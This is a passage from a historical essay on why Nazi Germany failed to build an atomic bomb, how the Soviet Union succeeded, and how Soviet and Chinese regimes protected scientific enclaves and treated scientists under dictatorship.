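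Popp and colleagues also consider whether Germany could have built a bomb. They rule out a uranium bomb, because it would have required plants like those that consumed most of the Manhattan Project's money. They think Germany had a very small chance of building a few plutonium bombs if an all-out effort had begun by about mid-1940. The bombs would have had to be ready during 1944, about four years later, to affect the war. The Allies took more than five years to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to their first test, so Germany would have had to be at least a year faster, with fewer resources and under air attack. Popp and colleagues argue that the Allies could have finished the early research much sooner if they had organised and funded it well, which makes the four-year schedule conceivable, but only if hardly anything went wrong.

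### Doctrine and the lost physicists

Doctrine did not keep modern physicists out of the uranium project or prevent them from using their theories, so the rejection of "Jewish physics" probably did not stop it. Deutsche Physik was already losing influence when the war began, and Army Ordnance relied on Heisenberg, the movement's best-known target, for the theory of the reactor. *Werner Heisenberg (1901-1976)* describes theorists who saw the uranium work as a chance to prove themselves useful after years of mockery for their "Jewish speculations". The same essay says that Heisenberg's colleagues regarded his takeover of the Berlin institute in 1942 as a victory over "German" physics.

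Doctrine may have harmed the project somewhat, though indirectly. Popp and de Klerk partly attribute its weak political support to a lack of interest in "Jewish" science. The physicist Karl Wirtz recalled that researchers who disliked the regime did not trust those who supported it. Heisenberg said at Farm Hall that the state had trusted physicists too little to approve a large project, even if they had wanted one. Bernstein and Cassidy doubt this because by 1942 the authorities trusted Heisenberg enough to let him travel to neutral Switzerland.

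Germany also had few cyclotrons, which physicists needed to produce and study plutonium before they had a reactor. Nine of the 14 operating worldwide in 1939 were in the United States. Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn and a cyclotron in Heidelberg that was not ready until 1944. Popp and colleagues call the army's neglect of cyclotrons an unsolved riddle. Hostility to modern physics probably does not explain it, because Speer offered in 1942 to build cyclotrons as large as the American ones, and Heisenberg declined, citing a lack of experience.

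The expulsion of Jewish scientists, which had large measured effects on German universities, is a more serious possible explanation. The refugees clearly contributed to the Allied bomb. The memorandum by Frisch and Peierls led to an official British study when the Americans were less sure of the principles. As late as May 1941, an American committee was still considering the wrong kind of chain reaction, although American scientists had access to the British discussions. According to Popp and de Klerk, refugees from Germany later formed the core of the group that developed the bomb at Los Alamos. The refugees also had good reason to fear their former colleagues. Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian-born physicist, warned that Germany might have six plutonium bombs by the end of 1942. Walker thinks the United States would hardly have spent so much on its own project without credible reports of a German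 one.

It is harder to show that Germany failed because these people had left, and their expulsion probably contributed more to the Allies' success than to Germany's failure. Frisch and Peierls had studied under many of the same teachers as the men who stayed, and Popp and colleagues think the remaining physicists were more than capable of writing a similar memorandum. A larger and more argumentative community of theorists might have corrected Heisenberg's mistakes, some of which nobody noticed until the end of the war, but it could not have supplied the factories.

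### Rivals, time and industry

Several organisations competed for the work. Besides Army Ordnance and the Research Council, the Post Ministry supported a separate laboratory under the inventor Manfred von Ardenne, whom most of the physicists disliked. Heisenberg and Diebner ran rival reactor experiments and divided the scarce heavy water that both designs needed. Diebner's lattice of uranium cubes worked better than Heisenberg's plates, yet Heisenberg's group did not adopt a lattice until its experiment at Haigerloch. Wirtz later wrote that the two groups could have achieved a chain reaction if they had combined their supplies.

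The state managed its own resources no better. It shipped 370 tonnes of uranium oxide from occupied Belgium to Germany, but the researchers received none. In 1941 the army conscripted ten of the Berlin institute's younger staff as soldiers. In *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013), the historian Alex Wellerstein lists poor coordination and a lack of shared knowledge among the project's many problems. With better management, Germany might have had a working reactor before the Americans did, but a small research reactor would still have left it years from a bomb.

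The course of the war better explains the decision of 1942. In the summer of 1940, when an all-out effort might still have had a chance, Germany had just defeated France and saw no need for a new weapon. By the winter of 1941 it needed weapons too urgently to wait several years. In the same months, as Reed points out, the Americans expanded their work because they thought a nuclear weapon could decide a long war. Nazi ideology contributed indirectly, because it was one of Hitler's reasons for invading the Soviet Union. But any government with an army in trouble outside Moscow might have cut its long-term research.

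Industrial capacity limited what Germany could have done even with more time. According to the historian Michael Neufeld, Walker showed that Germany never had the resources for a bomb. That seems right for a uranium bomb, since the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost 1.2 billion dollars and used nearly 1% of American electricity by the end of the war. But the American plutonium works at Hanford cost 390 million dollars, about half as much as Germany's V-2 programme, so money alone did not rule out a plutonium bomb. Germany would also have needed skilled workers and materials that its armed forces were already demanding, and probably underground sites to protect the plants from bombing.

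Allied attacks did their main damage too late to explain the decision. Germany depended on a captured Norwegian plant for heavy water, and saboteurs crippled it only in February 1943, eight months after the meeting with Speer. Bombing and shortages then delayed the reactor and Harteck's work on separating uranium isotopes. The attacks would have mattered far more if Germany had built large plants. Weizsäcker said at Farm Hall that the Allies would have smashed them.

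Fear of failure also discouraged the scientists from asking for more resources. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to recommend employing 120,000 men. Bagge thought that the physicists would have been executed if Germany had spent ten billion marks without success. Abraham Esau, who ran the project for the Research Council until the end of 1943, warned them that they could end up behind barbed wire if they talked of a bomb and had not produced one after two years. They therefore had a reason to promise little, whereas fear later led Chinese officials to promise too much during the Great Leap Forward. The estimate the physicists gave Speer was roughly right. The Americans, with far greater resources, needed about three years to build a bomb after the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942, and by then Germany had surrendered.

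## How the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb

In the spring of 1945 the Soviet atomic project was still a laboratory effort of at most about 1,000 people, the historian David Holloway estimates in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). On 29 August 1949 the project's scientists exploded a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan. During those four years Lysenko's followers shut down Soviet genetics, and the country was recovering from a war that had killed about 27 million of its people.

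### A school of physics

Most of the project's leading scientists came from the Leningrad Physico-Technical Institute, which Abram Joffe directed, or from institutes that grew out of it. They included Kurchatov, the theorist Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, who later ran the bomb laboratory. Unlike the Nazis, who had inherited their physicists, the Bolsheviks paid to train many of theirs. Chernyshev (2025), of the Russian nuclear weapons centre at Sarov, counts more than six institutes for modern physics founded between 1922 and 1934. These scientists also learned from foreigners while they still could. Khariton took his doctorate in Cambridge under Ernest Rutherford, and foreign physicists came to Soviet conferences on the atomic nucleus in the 1930s.

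In 1941 Zeldovich and Khariton calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tonnes. They started from a published paper by Rudolf Peierls, which he had also used for his memorandum with Otto Frisch. The German invasion in June stopped their work before they could publish it.

That October a Soviet spy in London, John Cairncross, passed on a secret British report that concluded a bomb was possible. Moscow did nothing with it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria, who ran the secret police and foreign intelligence, suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942, and Kurchatov took charge early the next year, although he doubted that a bomb could be ready in time for the war. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) lists what he had to start with, including 20 kilograms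 of uranium, two lathes and ten apartments. His Laboratory No. 2 in Moscow had 100 employees in 1944, including support staff. In September of that year, after a month studying 3,000 pages of new intelligence, Kurchatov wrote to Beria that the state of the Soviet work was "completely unsatisfactory". Beria took over the project in December.

### Knowing that a bomb works

Even then the project grew slowly. In May 1945 Beria and Kurchatov asked Stalin for another 400 people for the laboratory. On 20 August, two weeks after the Americans destroyed Hiroshima, Stalin set up a nine-member Special Committee under Beria to direct a crash programme. Kurchatov and Pyotr Kapitza were the only scientists on the committee. In January 1946 Stalin told Kurchatov to work on "a Russian scale" without trying to save money, as Kurchatov (1946) recorded in his notes of the meeting.

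Stalin learned from Hiroshima that an atomic bomb could work. He learned little physics from it, because his spies had already described the American bomb and reported that a test would take place in July 1945. But until someone had exploded a bomb, any government that paid for one risked spending a fortune on an idea that might fail for an unforeseen reason. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a bomb is worth 30 units to a government and costs 10 to attempt. If the leaders put the chance of success at one in five, the attempt is worth 6 on average, less than it costs, and they should refuse. If they put it at nine in ten, the attempt is worth 27 and they should go ahead. The Soviet government's decisions were consistent with this reasoning. Like the German government, it refused to make a large effort before 1945, but it made one as soon as it knew that success was possible.

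Engineers who know that a bomb can work also have an advantage when an experiment fails. They can assume that they made a mistake and keep looking for it, whereas a team working on an unproven idea has to consider giving up. The American government also narrowed the choice of methods by publishing an official account of its programme in August 1945. According to Chernyshev, Soviet publishers printed 30,000 copies of a translation and sold them for five roubles each.

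The destruction of Hiroshima was also better evidence than stolen documents, because after it nobody could think that the whole project was a deception. Beria had suspected that the British and Americans were luring the Soviet Union into an expensive dead end. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* quotes his warning to the scientists that if the material proved deceptive, "down you all go into the cellars!"

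### Labour, uranium and captured Germans

By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working for the project, according to official figures that Holloway cites. About 200,000 mined uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany. Over 100,000 searched for it or mined it in the Soviet Union, and over 200,000 worked in construction. That left about 100,000 in the laboratories and plants. Trained people were much scarcer. At the end of 1945 the main Soviet physics institutes employed just over 340 physicists, of whom about 140 worked on the nucleus. The government created special university faculties to train more, and by 1950 they were producing 1,200 specialists a year.

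Many of the labourers were prisoners. In December 1944 Stalin transferred uranium mining to the NKVD, Beria's ministry, which ran the labour camps. Zhores Medvedev writes in *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag* that this solved the labour shortage. The Moscow Times' *The Slaves Who Built the Soviet Atomic Bomb* cites American intelligence documents estimating that about 60,000 Soviet convicts and 25,000 captured soldiers who had fought on the German side worked at Chelyabinsk-40, the site in the Urals where the Soviet Union made its plutonium. Such plants could be built without forced labour, since the Americans had built similar ones with paid workers. But the ruined Soviet Union had little machinery and few consumer goods to pay people with, and using prisoners let the government manage without either.

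Uranium was the material in shortest supply. Soviet mines produced 2 tonnes of ore concentrate in 1944 and 7 tonnes in 1945, while the first experimental reactor alone needed almost 50 tonnes of uranium. General Groves believed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium supplies. The Soviet Union overcame the shortage by occupying Central Europe. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the mountains along the border between East Germany and Czechoslovakia, and by 1949 about 73% of the Soviet Union's uranium had come from those two countries.

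Soviet scientists had also gone to Germany in May 1945 to look for equipment, documents and colleagues. Khariton and another physicist, Isaak Kikoin, found 100 tonnes of uranium oxide hidden in a small town. Khariton later recalled Kurchatov's estimate of how much time the uranium saved. Holloway gives it as a year in building the first reactor, and Chernyshev gives it as "several years".

Between 200 and 250 German specialists worked for the project in the Soviet Union. The most important was Nikolaus Riehl, a chemist born in St Petersburg, who showed a Soviet factory how to make pure uranium metal and became a Hero of Socialist Labour, the country's highest civilian honour. The Germans did not design the bomb. Soviet officials used them as advisers and kept them away from the weapons laboratory. Oleynikov (2000), in *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project*, thinks materials from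 Germany mattered as much as the specialists' skills. For nearly five years after the war, almost every electronic component that Soviet laboratories used came from Germany.

Oleynikov estimates that German resources of all kinds saved the Soviet bomb project up to five years. That is probably too high, because he assumes that the project would otherwise have taken about ten years, as American analysts expected. Those analysts underestimated both Soviet engineers and how much uranium prospectors would find once Stalin made the search a priority.

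### What the spies saved

The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos in 1944 with the British delegation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025) places him at a secret 1946 meeting there on the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and data on plutonium when Soviet physicists did not yet have any to study. He confessed in January 1950. The police arrested him the next month, and a court sentenced him to 14 years in prison, according to the London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs*. *Oscar Seborer*, an article from Los Alamos, also names Theodore Hall and David Greenglass as spies at the laboratory.

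Most estimates of the time that espionage saved the Soviet Union range from six months to two years. In November 1950 Gordon Dean, the chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, said that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by one to two years, according to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *GREAT HELP GIVEN RUSSIA BY BRITISH SPY*. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate of six months to two years. Kovalchuk and colleagues credit Soviet intelligence as a whole with saving about a year, and an article from the Federation of American Scientists mentions estimates of about two years. According to a summary by the Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), Holloway thought that stolen secrets saved months or even years.

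These are educated guesses, and some came from people with an interest in the answer. Blaming a traitor was less embarrassing for an American official than admitting that Soviet scientists were good. In the 1990s retired Soviet intelligence officers claimed the main credit for the bomb, and Khariton and Smirnov replied for the physicists in *The Khariton version*. The scientists admitted that the stolen material had kept them from following false trails, but insisted that it had left them many questions to answer.

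How much time espionage saved also depends on what was holding the project up. Plutonium production and bomb design went on at the same time, so the test had to wait for whichever finished later. Kovalchuk and colleagues write that the plants had made enough plutonium by mid-1949. The stolen design therefore saved two years if Soviet designers would otherwise have needed until mid-1951 to produce a reliable bomb, but no time if they could have done it by early 1949. Espionage could still have saved time by helping Kurchatov choose production methods. But even perfect information was useless without uranium, which is why Chernyshev argues that starting the crash programme earlier would hardly have produced a bomb sooner.

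The Soviet effort took about a year longer than the American one, even though Soviet scientists had a description of the finished weapon. This suggests that building the industry took most of the time.

#### A check on the scientists

Beria knew no physics and did not trust the physicists. When Kurchatov started the first reactor in December 1946, Beria asked how he could be sure that it was working. On another visit he asked the physicist Anatoly Alexandrov how he could know that a piece of metal was plutonium. Alexandrov told him to feel that it was warm, and Beria replied that someone might have heated it. After the 1949 test he asked a physicist who had watched an American nuclear test in 1946 whether the two explosions looked the same.

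Beria could check what his scientists told him against the stolen papers. If their results agreed with American data that most of them had never seen, they were probably neither mistaken nor lying. Measurements in Moscow could also expose forged figures in the intelligence from London. Chinese leaders had no comparable way to check harvest figures during the Great Leap Forward.

One weakness of the arrangement was that Kurchatov himself read and assessed the intelligence, so Beria could use it to test Kurchatov's subordinates more easily than to test Kurchatov. Secrecy also wasted some effort, because Kurchatov could not tell his staff where an answer came from and they had to work it out again before they could use it. Some of them thought a second Soviet team was working on the same problems, and others admired what they took to be Kurchatov's intuition.

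### Fear and privilege

Kapitza was the only member of the Special Committee who openly objected to Beria. Late in 1945 he wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who could wave the baton but couldn't read the score. In a postscript he asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, because he meant it as useful advice, not a denunciation. He also wanted Soviet scientists to find their own way to a bomb instead of following the Americans. Stalin kept Beria and the American design. Kapitza left the committee and in 1946 lost his institute. His son told PBS that he then spent seven years in the countryside, doing research in a makeshift laboratory.

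Stalin had doubts about other scientists too. At his meeting with Kurchatov in January 1946, according to Kurchatov, someone questioned whether Kapitza, Joffe, Sergei Vavilov and the physicist Abram Alikhanov were working for the good of the Motherland. But the project tolerated people whom the regime would normally have considered suspect. Khariton was Jewish and had studied in England. His father had been exiled by Lenin, and his mother lived in Jerusalem. A secret policeman once told him at a banquet that many people wrote letters denouncing him, but said he believed none of the letters. One official report criticized Khariton for choosing staff for their professional qualifications and paying too little attention to their politics.

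When party inspectors found that the physicist Lev Altshuler had defended genetics, Khariton told Beria that the laboratory needed him. Beria asked whether it really did, and then left Altshuler alone. Lev Landau, who did calculations for the bomb, was a harder case. In 1957 the KGB, the successor to Beria's secret police, recorded that he had been making anti-Soviet remarks for ten years and had spoken of "Bolshevik fascism". Its report, in the Bukovsky Archive's *Landau on Hungary and Bolshevik fascism* (2017), still lists him as head of theory at his institute.

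In March 1946 Stalin signed a list of prizes for specific achievements. The leader of the team that developed a working method for producing plutonium was to receive a million roubles, a quarter of what the government had allotted Laboratory No. 2 for the whole of 1944. After the test the government decorated more than 800 people. A story went round that Beria had prepared a list of punishments in case the bomb failed, and had replaced each execution with the title of Hero of Socialist Labour. Holloway doubts that the list existed, but thinks the story shows how the scientists understood their situation. The speed of the project damaged other workers' health. Chernyshev writes that hundreds of people at the plutonium works received high doses of radiation, and that half of them were girls and young women.

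Fear did not lead to the kind of false reporting that ruined Chinese agriculture. Kurchatov at first promised a bomb for 1947. When the project fell behind, Beria told Stalin, who postponed the deadlines without punishing anyone severely. Later the first plutonium reactor had to close for a year. Everyone involved knew that the work would end in a test that no one could fake, so there was little point in hiding a delay.

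Fear made the scientists cautious. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the American bomb because they were under pressure to work quickly. The Americans had already proved their design over Nagasaki, and if a Soviet design had failed its first test, Beria might have suspected sabotage.

### Beyond the stolen design

The Soviet hydrogen bomb owed much less to espionage than the atomic bomb did. In 1948 Fuchs handed over information on the American ideas of 1946, and the Soviet leaders set up two groups to study the problem. Only Zeldovich's group received the intelligence. The other group, under Igor Tamm, included two young theorists, Andrei Sakharov and Vitaly Ginzburg, who supplied the main ideas for a different design. The American scheme Fuchs had described proved unworkable, so Tamm's group may have benefited from not seeing it.

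Soviet scientists tested Sakharov's design in August 1953. It exploded with the force of about 400,000 tonnes of TNT (400 kilotons). An American device tested in November 1952 had been about 25 times as powerful, at some ten megatons. An American panel under Hans Bethe judged that the Soviet device was not a "true" hydrogen bomb, because most of its energy came from fission. Soviet scientists replied that a bomber could carry it, according to another article from the Atomic Heritage Foundation. The historians Alex Wellerstein and Edward Geist argue in Physics Today's *the secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* that Soviet leaders wanted the device as a useful weapon and that it was crucial to the more powerful bomb that followed.

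Sakharov and Zeldovich's teams tested that bomb in November 1955. Shortly before the test, Kurchatov, Khariton and two officials told the party leaders that they did not know whether the Americans had thought of the same principle, but guessed from the size of the American explosions that they had. Holloway takes this as evidence that the Soviets had not stolen the principle. But he adds that their discovery was not wholly independent, because American tests had shown what was possible. The Soviet Union lagged the United States by about three years on this type of bomb, compared with four on the atomic bomb.

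American decisions also determined when the work became urgent. Soviet physicists recommended a hydrogen bomb in the summer of 1949, but Beria did nothing until President Truman announced the American programme on 31 January 1950. Stalin signed the decrees for a Soviet one within a month. He had no proof that such a bomb would work, but the project already had factories and a successful atomic test, and the American decision to try was enough to persuade him.

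Accounts from Russian institutions are more patriotic. Kovalchuk and colleagues, of the Kurchatov Institute, write that the first reactor demonstrated "the complete self-sufficiency of Soviet science and industry", but German uranium was essential to it. They also claim that the Soviet Union overtook the United States by creating the hydrogen bomb in 1953, and they date the Manhattan Project from 1940, two years too early. Chernyshev writes in his summary that the country succeeded in complete isolation and "without any assistance", but in the article itself he calls intelligence paramount until 1945 and gives figures for foreign uranium and German specialists. Both accounts have useful archival detail, but each comes from an institution celebrating its own past.

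### Why the project succeeded

The Soviet political system changed little between 1944, when Kurchatov had 100 employees, and 1949, when he had a bomb, so terror and official doctrine cannot explain the difference. The country already had good physicists in 1944. After August 1945 it also had proof that a bomb was possible, a leader willing to accept any sacrifice to build one, and access to enough uranium. Germany had good physicists too, but its government had to decide in 1942 without that proof, and it gave the work low priority.

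A fanatical state can thus match the frontier in a project of its choice if it has trained people, gives the project unlimited priority and pursues a goal that others have shown to be achievable. Dictatorship made the priority easier to enforce, because nobody could object publicly when Stalin spent heavily on a bomb during the famine that followed the war. But it did not make the work efficient. Oleynikov describes a quarrel between Beria's ministry and the ministry of the chemical industry, which refused to have a heavy-water plant on any of its sites. The builders had to put the plant in the Arctic city of Norilsk, where it never worked reliably, and the government closed it in 1962. The project survived such mistakes because it was pursuing several methods at once and could continue if one failed.

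The Soviet Union also remained behind the United States after its 1949 test. Chernyshev estimates that by the end of that year the United States had produced about 950 kilograms of plutonium for weapons and the Soviet Union had produced 19. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many nuclear weapons as the United States through most of the 1950s.

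## Protected enclaves inside ideological states

The physicists who built Stalin's atomic bomb kept their jobs and their theories while Lysenko's followers purged biology. Later Soviet and Chinese leaders made similar exceptions for other work they badly wanted. In a typical enclave, a patron near the top of the state gave a group of specialists money and kept doctrinal inspectors away from them. Managers could then hire skilled people whose politics were suspect, and the specialists could argue freely about technical questions. They often had better food and housing than the people around them, and they could read foreign publications that were closed to the public. In return they gave up much of their freedom to travel, publish and talk about their work, which kept both their secrets and their habit of free argument from spreading outside the enclave.

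### Tupolev's prison bureau

An enclave could work without much comfort. In 1930 the Soviet secret police began using imprisoned engineers as designers in prisons that became known as *sharashkas*. The most famous held Andrei Tupolev, whose aircraft set 78 world records. According to Russian Life, the police arrested him in 1937 on a false charge of selling military secrets to the Nazis. Stalin soon realised he needed his aircraft designers, and late in 1938 he authorised a special prison near Moscow where they could work.

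A HistoryNet review of the engineer Leonid Kerber's memoir describes 150 specialists in Tupolev's prison bureau. Their guards did not starve or torture them, but they worked under constant threat of reprisal. Stalin sent his specifications through Beria. According to the Iofe Center's *Kerber Leonid Lvovich*, Kerber was serving eight years in a northern labour camp for "sabotage" when the police moved him to the bureau in early 1940. They freed him in May 1941, and he stayed on as a civilian employee. Tupolev left custody that July. The rocket engineer Sergei Korolev also got out of the camps because of Tupolev's bureau (NASA, 2013).

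The prisoners designed two successful bombers, the Pe-2 and the Tu-2. According to Vintage Aviation News' *Today in Aviation History*, Stalin halted production of the Tu-2 in 1942 because he wanted fighters and ground-attack aircraft first. Few Tu-2s therefore reached the front before the summer of 1944. VVS Air War's *Aviation design in the Gulag and the development of the Tu-2* (2016) credits the project with giving Tupolev's team experience that shaped its later bombers. Frightened prisoners can evidently do advanced engineering, but nothing suggests that prison improved their work. The police had executed many of Tupolev's colleagues and kept the survivors from design work for a year or more, so the prison bureau recovered part of the capacity that the terror had destroyed.

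### Closed cities and Akademgorodok

The designers of Soviet nuclear weapons lived far better than Tupolev's prisoners, though also behind a fence. When the government built Khariton's laboratory at Sarov in 1946, it removed the town from the maps. Residents needed permission to leave, and their shops stocked food that was scarce elsewhere.

Akademgorodok was an unfenced science town in the forest outside Novosibirsk. Khrushchev approved it in 1957 at the urging of the mathematician Mikhail Lavrentyev, who wanted research institutes far from Moscow's ministries and academic quarrels. Young scientists could get a flat and a laboratory there years earlier than in Moscow. The town had an institute of genetics even while Lysenko was still advising Khrushchev. Khrushchev forced out the institute's first director, Nikolai Dubinin, but it survived under a new one.

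Distance from Moscow protected technical debate better than political debate. In the 1960s, the clubs of Akademgorodok, a Siberian science town, held unusually open discussions. In 1968, 46 people in the town signed a letter protesting the closed trial of several dissidents in Moscow. The party reprimanded the signatories, some lost their posts, and the clubs closed or became more cautious.

### China's bomb and the Cultural Revolution

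China's most senior leaders backed its nuclear programme. Zhang (2024), in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*, dates the programme's start to January 1955. The Soviet Union promised China a model atomic bomb in 1957 and withdrew the promise two years later. In November 1962 the programme came under a special commission of Premier Zhou Enlai, seven vice premiers and seven ministers. China exploded an atomic bomb in October 1964 and its first hydrogen device in December 1966, a faster transition than that of any of the other four early nuclear powers.

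The researchers had privileged access to foreign publications, but it helped them little. With special permission, they borrowed every issue of *The New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from a Beijing library and searched them for clues to the hydrogen bomb. They found one sentence, which praised a "brilliant idea" of the American physicist Edward Teller without explaining it. They made more progress by debating the problem in a series of meetings.

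Much of the work took place at Plant 221, a secret town on a high grassland in Qinghai province. Liu (2015), in *Factory 221*, describes the early base as ramshackle and tells of a young driver who arrived in 1958 expecting to grow potatoes. Yin (2021), in *The Agony of Jinyintan*, explains how the authorities isolated the plant. Staff from different units took different routes to work and could not discuss their jobs with one another, censors read their letters, and their families did not know where they were. Yin, a former police official in the province, had investigated what happened to the herders who previously lived there. In 1958 the police arrested 734 people in a county of 19,000 for plotting a rebellion. Of these, 631 belonged to wolf-hunting teams that the county government had organised. The Independent's *Plant 221*, drawing on Yin's account, adds that officials drove out up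 to 9,000 herders and that hundreds died on the way.

In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, a campaign to purge the party and the country of supposed enemies. The party's plan for the campaign, issued that August, promised to spare scientists and technicians who were patriotic, worked hard and did not oppose the party. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* connects this concession with the nuclear programme.

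Zhou tried to enforce the exemption, with mixed results. In June 1968 members of a radical faction beat the missile metallurgist Yao Tongbin to death. Zhou then ordered officials to list the most important weapons scientists and protect them, by force if necessary. Those he shielded included Qian Xuesen, the best-known missile scientist. Zhao Jiuzhang, who had helped to plan China's first satellite, killed himself that October. The encyclopaedia article *Cultural Revolution* names him and Yao among the many scholars who died by violence or suicide. At Plant 221, the Soviet help of the 1950s had become grounds for suspicion. Wei Shijie, a physicist who worked there, told The Independent that interrogators clubbed Qian Jin, one of the plant's top scientists, who died a few days later. By Wei's count, officials detained about 4,000 people in the nuclear project, and about 50 were executed, beaten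 to death or driven to suicide.

China nevertheless tested a full-scale hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched a satellite in April 1970. Theorists had solved the bomb's main problem by early 1966, before the purge began, so the test is weaker evidence that the enclave worked than its date suggests. Later work went more slowly. China did not fly an intercontinental missile over its full range until 1980, although poverty and the loss of Soviet help also contributed to the delay. Zhou's protection probably saved projects that were well advanced, but it did not give scientists normal working conditions.

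#### Qian Xuesen

Qian had gone to the United States as a student in 1935 and learned rocketry there. He became a leading aerodynamicist at the California Institute of Technology and helped found its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In 1950, at the height of American anti-communism, the government accused him of having belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s and withdrew his security clearance. He denied the accusation and decided to go home. Officials detained him briefly and then kept him in the country for five more years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He sailed for China in September 1955, after negotiations that also covered Americans held there, and took charge of China's new missile research institute the next year.

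A democracy had handed an expert to a rival because of his supposed politics, much as Germany had driven experts to its rivals because of their ancestry. His effect on Chinese missiles is hard to measure, since China also received Soviet rockets and advisers in the late 1950s. In June 1958 a Beijing newspaper printed an article under his name arguing that sunlight could in theory support grain harvests many times larger than existing ones. The article, on a subject outside his field, lent a famous scientist's authority to the false harvest claims of the Great Leap Forward.

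### Loyal or competent subordinates

Able people are useful to a dictator but can also help overthrow him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this danger in "Dictators and Their Viziers". The political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls it the first model of the choice between loyalty and competence. Sonin describes it as a "toy model" in *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but no precise forecasts.

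In the model, a ruler appoints a chief adviser, or vizier, whom an enemy may later invite to join a plot. A competent vizier can judge which enemies are strong enough to win, so he knows when betraying the ruler would benefit him. A mediocre vizier finds it safer to refuse because he can't tell strong enemies from weak ones.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an enemy appears half the time and that four enemies in ten would win with the vizier's help. A vizier joins only if he thinks the plot has a better than even chance. The mediocre vizier can't tell strong enemies from weak ones, so he sees a 40% chance every time and always refuses. The competent vizier recognises the strong enemies and joins them, so the ruler's chance of falling is 0.5 × 0.4, or 20%. If the ruler values his position at 100 units, appointing the competent vizier brings an expected loss of 20 units. He should appoint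 the mediocre man unless the competent one's work is worth at least 20 units more. If the ruler is more secure and only one enemy in ten could win, the expected loss falls to 5 units.

Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak, vulnerable dictators to surround themselves with mediocre subordinates and secure ones to tolerate talent. By the same reasoning, a ruler facing a war or an arms race may accept a dangerous expert because the expert's work has become more valuable. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) bases a later model on subordinates' prospects if their ruler fell. Able subordinates have better prospects under a new ruler, so they have less reason to defend the current one.

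These models are about people close to power, but they may help explain why enclaves appeal to dictators. A bomb designer in a remote, guarded town commands no troops and seldom meets anyone who does, so the ruler can use his talent at little risk. A prison reduces the risk further. But the models explain Stalin's use of engineers better than his arrests of them, since Tupolev was never in a position to lead a coup.

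### Patrons and policemen

An enclave is safe only while someone powerful wants its results and can restrain the police. The Soviet bomb project survived the arrest of its head, Lavrentiy Beria, in June 1953 because the new leaders wanted nuclear weapons as much as he had. They gave the project its own ministry.

Russian researchers on hypersonic flight (more than five times the speed of sound) have been less fortunate. The Kremlin wants hypersonic missiles, yet T-invariant's *The Old to Prison, the Young to the Exit* counts 11 physicists in the field prosecuted for treason in 11 years. Three came from one institute in Akademgorodok. In May 2026 a court sentenced one of them, 82-year-old Valery Zvegintsev, to twelve and a half years in prison. His colleagues had complained in an open letter that the state judged their work by their publications and then treated publication as treason. When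 young researchers asked the regional security service what they could safely do, officials told them, more or less, to work well and do nothing bad, and some have left science.

The institute's former director, Aleksandr Shiplyuk, works in a prison sewing shop and has asked the authorities to set up something like a sharashka where he could use his training. One of his colleagues told T-invariant that the security service now cares more about how many people it arrests than about keeping secrets. If so, the scientists' usefulness to the army does not protect them, because the army's loss does not affect the officers who arrest them.

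### Secrecy and civilian industry

Closing off an enclave also keeps out critics. In June 1947 the Soviet government made unpublished discoveries in every field of science a state secret, according to *Academic science and secrecy in the late Stalin period* by Bukharin and Karpyuk. The next year Sergei Vavilov, president of the Academy of Sciences, wrote to Stalin that about 20 papers on cosmic rays were awaiting a decision on publication. He warned that secrecy "practically eliminates deep criticism of new works". In the draft of a second letter, he added that even highly experienced scientists made mistakes in this field and needed others to check their results.

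A large enclave can supply some of its own critics, and a weapons test will expose a serious error. Secrecy does more harm where no single test can expose such errors. In 1975, for example, officials hid the real cause of an accident at the Leningrad nuclear plant from other reactor operators. The plant's reactor was of a type descended from those that made plutonium for Soviet bombs.

Useful results also have trouble getting out of the enclaves. When an Academy institute planned an open laboratory for work with radioactive isotopes in 1951, all the equipment it needed was secret, and the Academy's president had to intervene. Large, prestigious projects could get such help. A once-secret laboratory at Obninsk opened the world's first nuclear power station in 1954 and presented it to an international conference in Geneva the next year (da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, *Socialist Internationalism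 and Science Diplomacy Across the Iron Curtain*). But most industrial improvements are too small to interest a minister, and a factory manager cannot ask for a better alloy if he doesn't know it exists. Soviet managers had a further reason not to ask, because stopping production to change a process put their output targets at risk, a problem of central planning that ending secrecy would not have solved.

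### Sakharov

People who are allowed to argue about physics can start to argue about politics. Andrei Sakharov, who had supplied a central idea for the Soviet hydrogen bomb, began with a technical question in the late 1950s, when he estimated how many people radioactive fallout from nuclear tests would eventually kill. In 1961 he asked Khrushchev not to resume testing, and Khrushchev told him in front of other scientists to leave politics to the politicians. In 1964 Sakharov helped persuade the Academy of Sciences to deny full membership to one of Lysenko's allies.

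In 1968 Sakharov wrote an essay calling for intellectual freedom and cooperation between the superpowers. After it circulated in typed copies and appeared in *The New York Times*, the authorities barred him from secret work. In January 1980, after he condemned the invasion of Afghanistan, they banished him to the closed city of Gorky, where he remained until December 1986.

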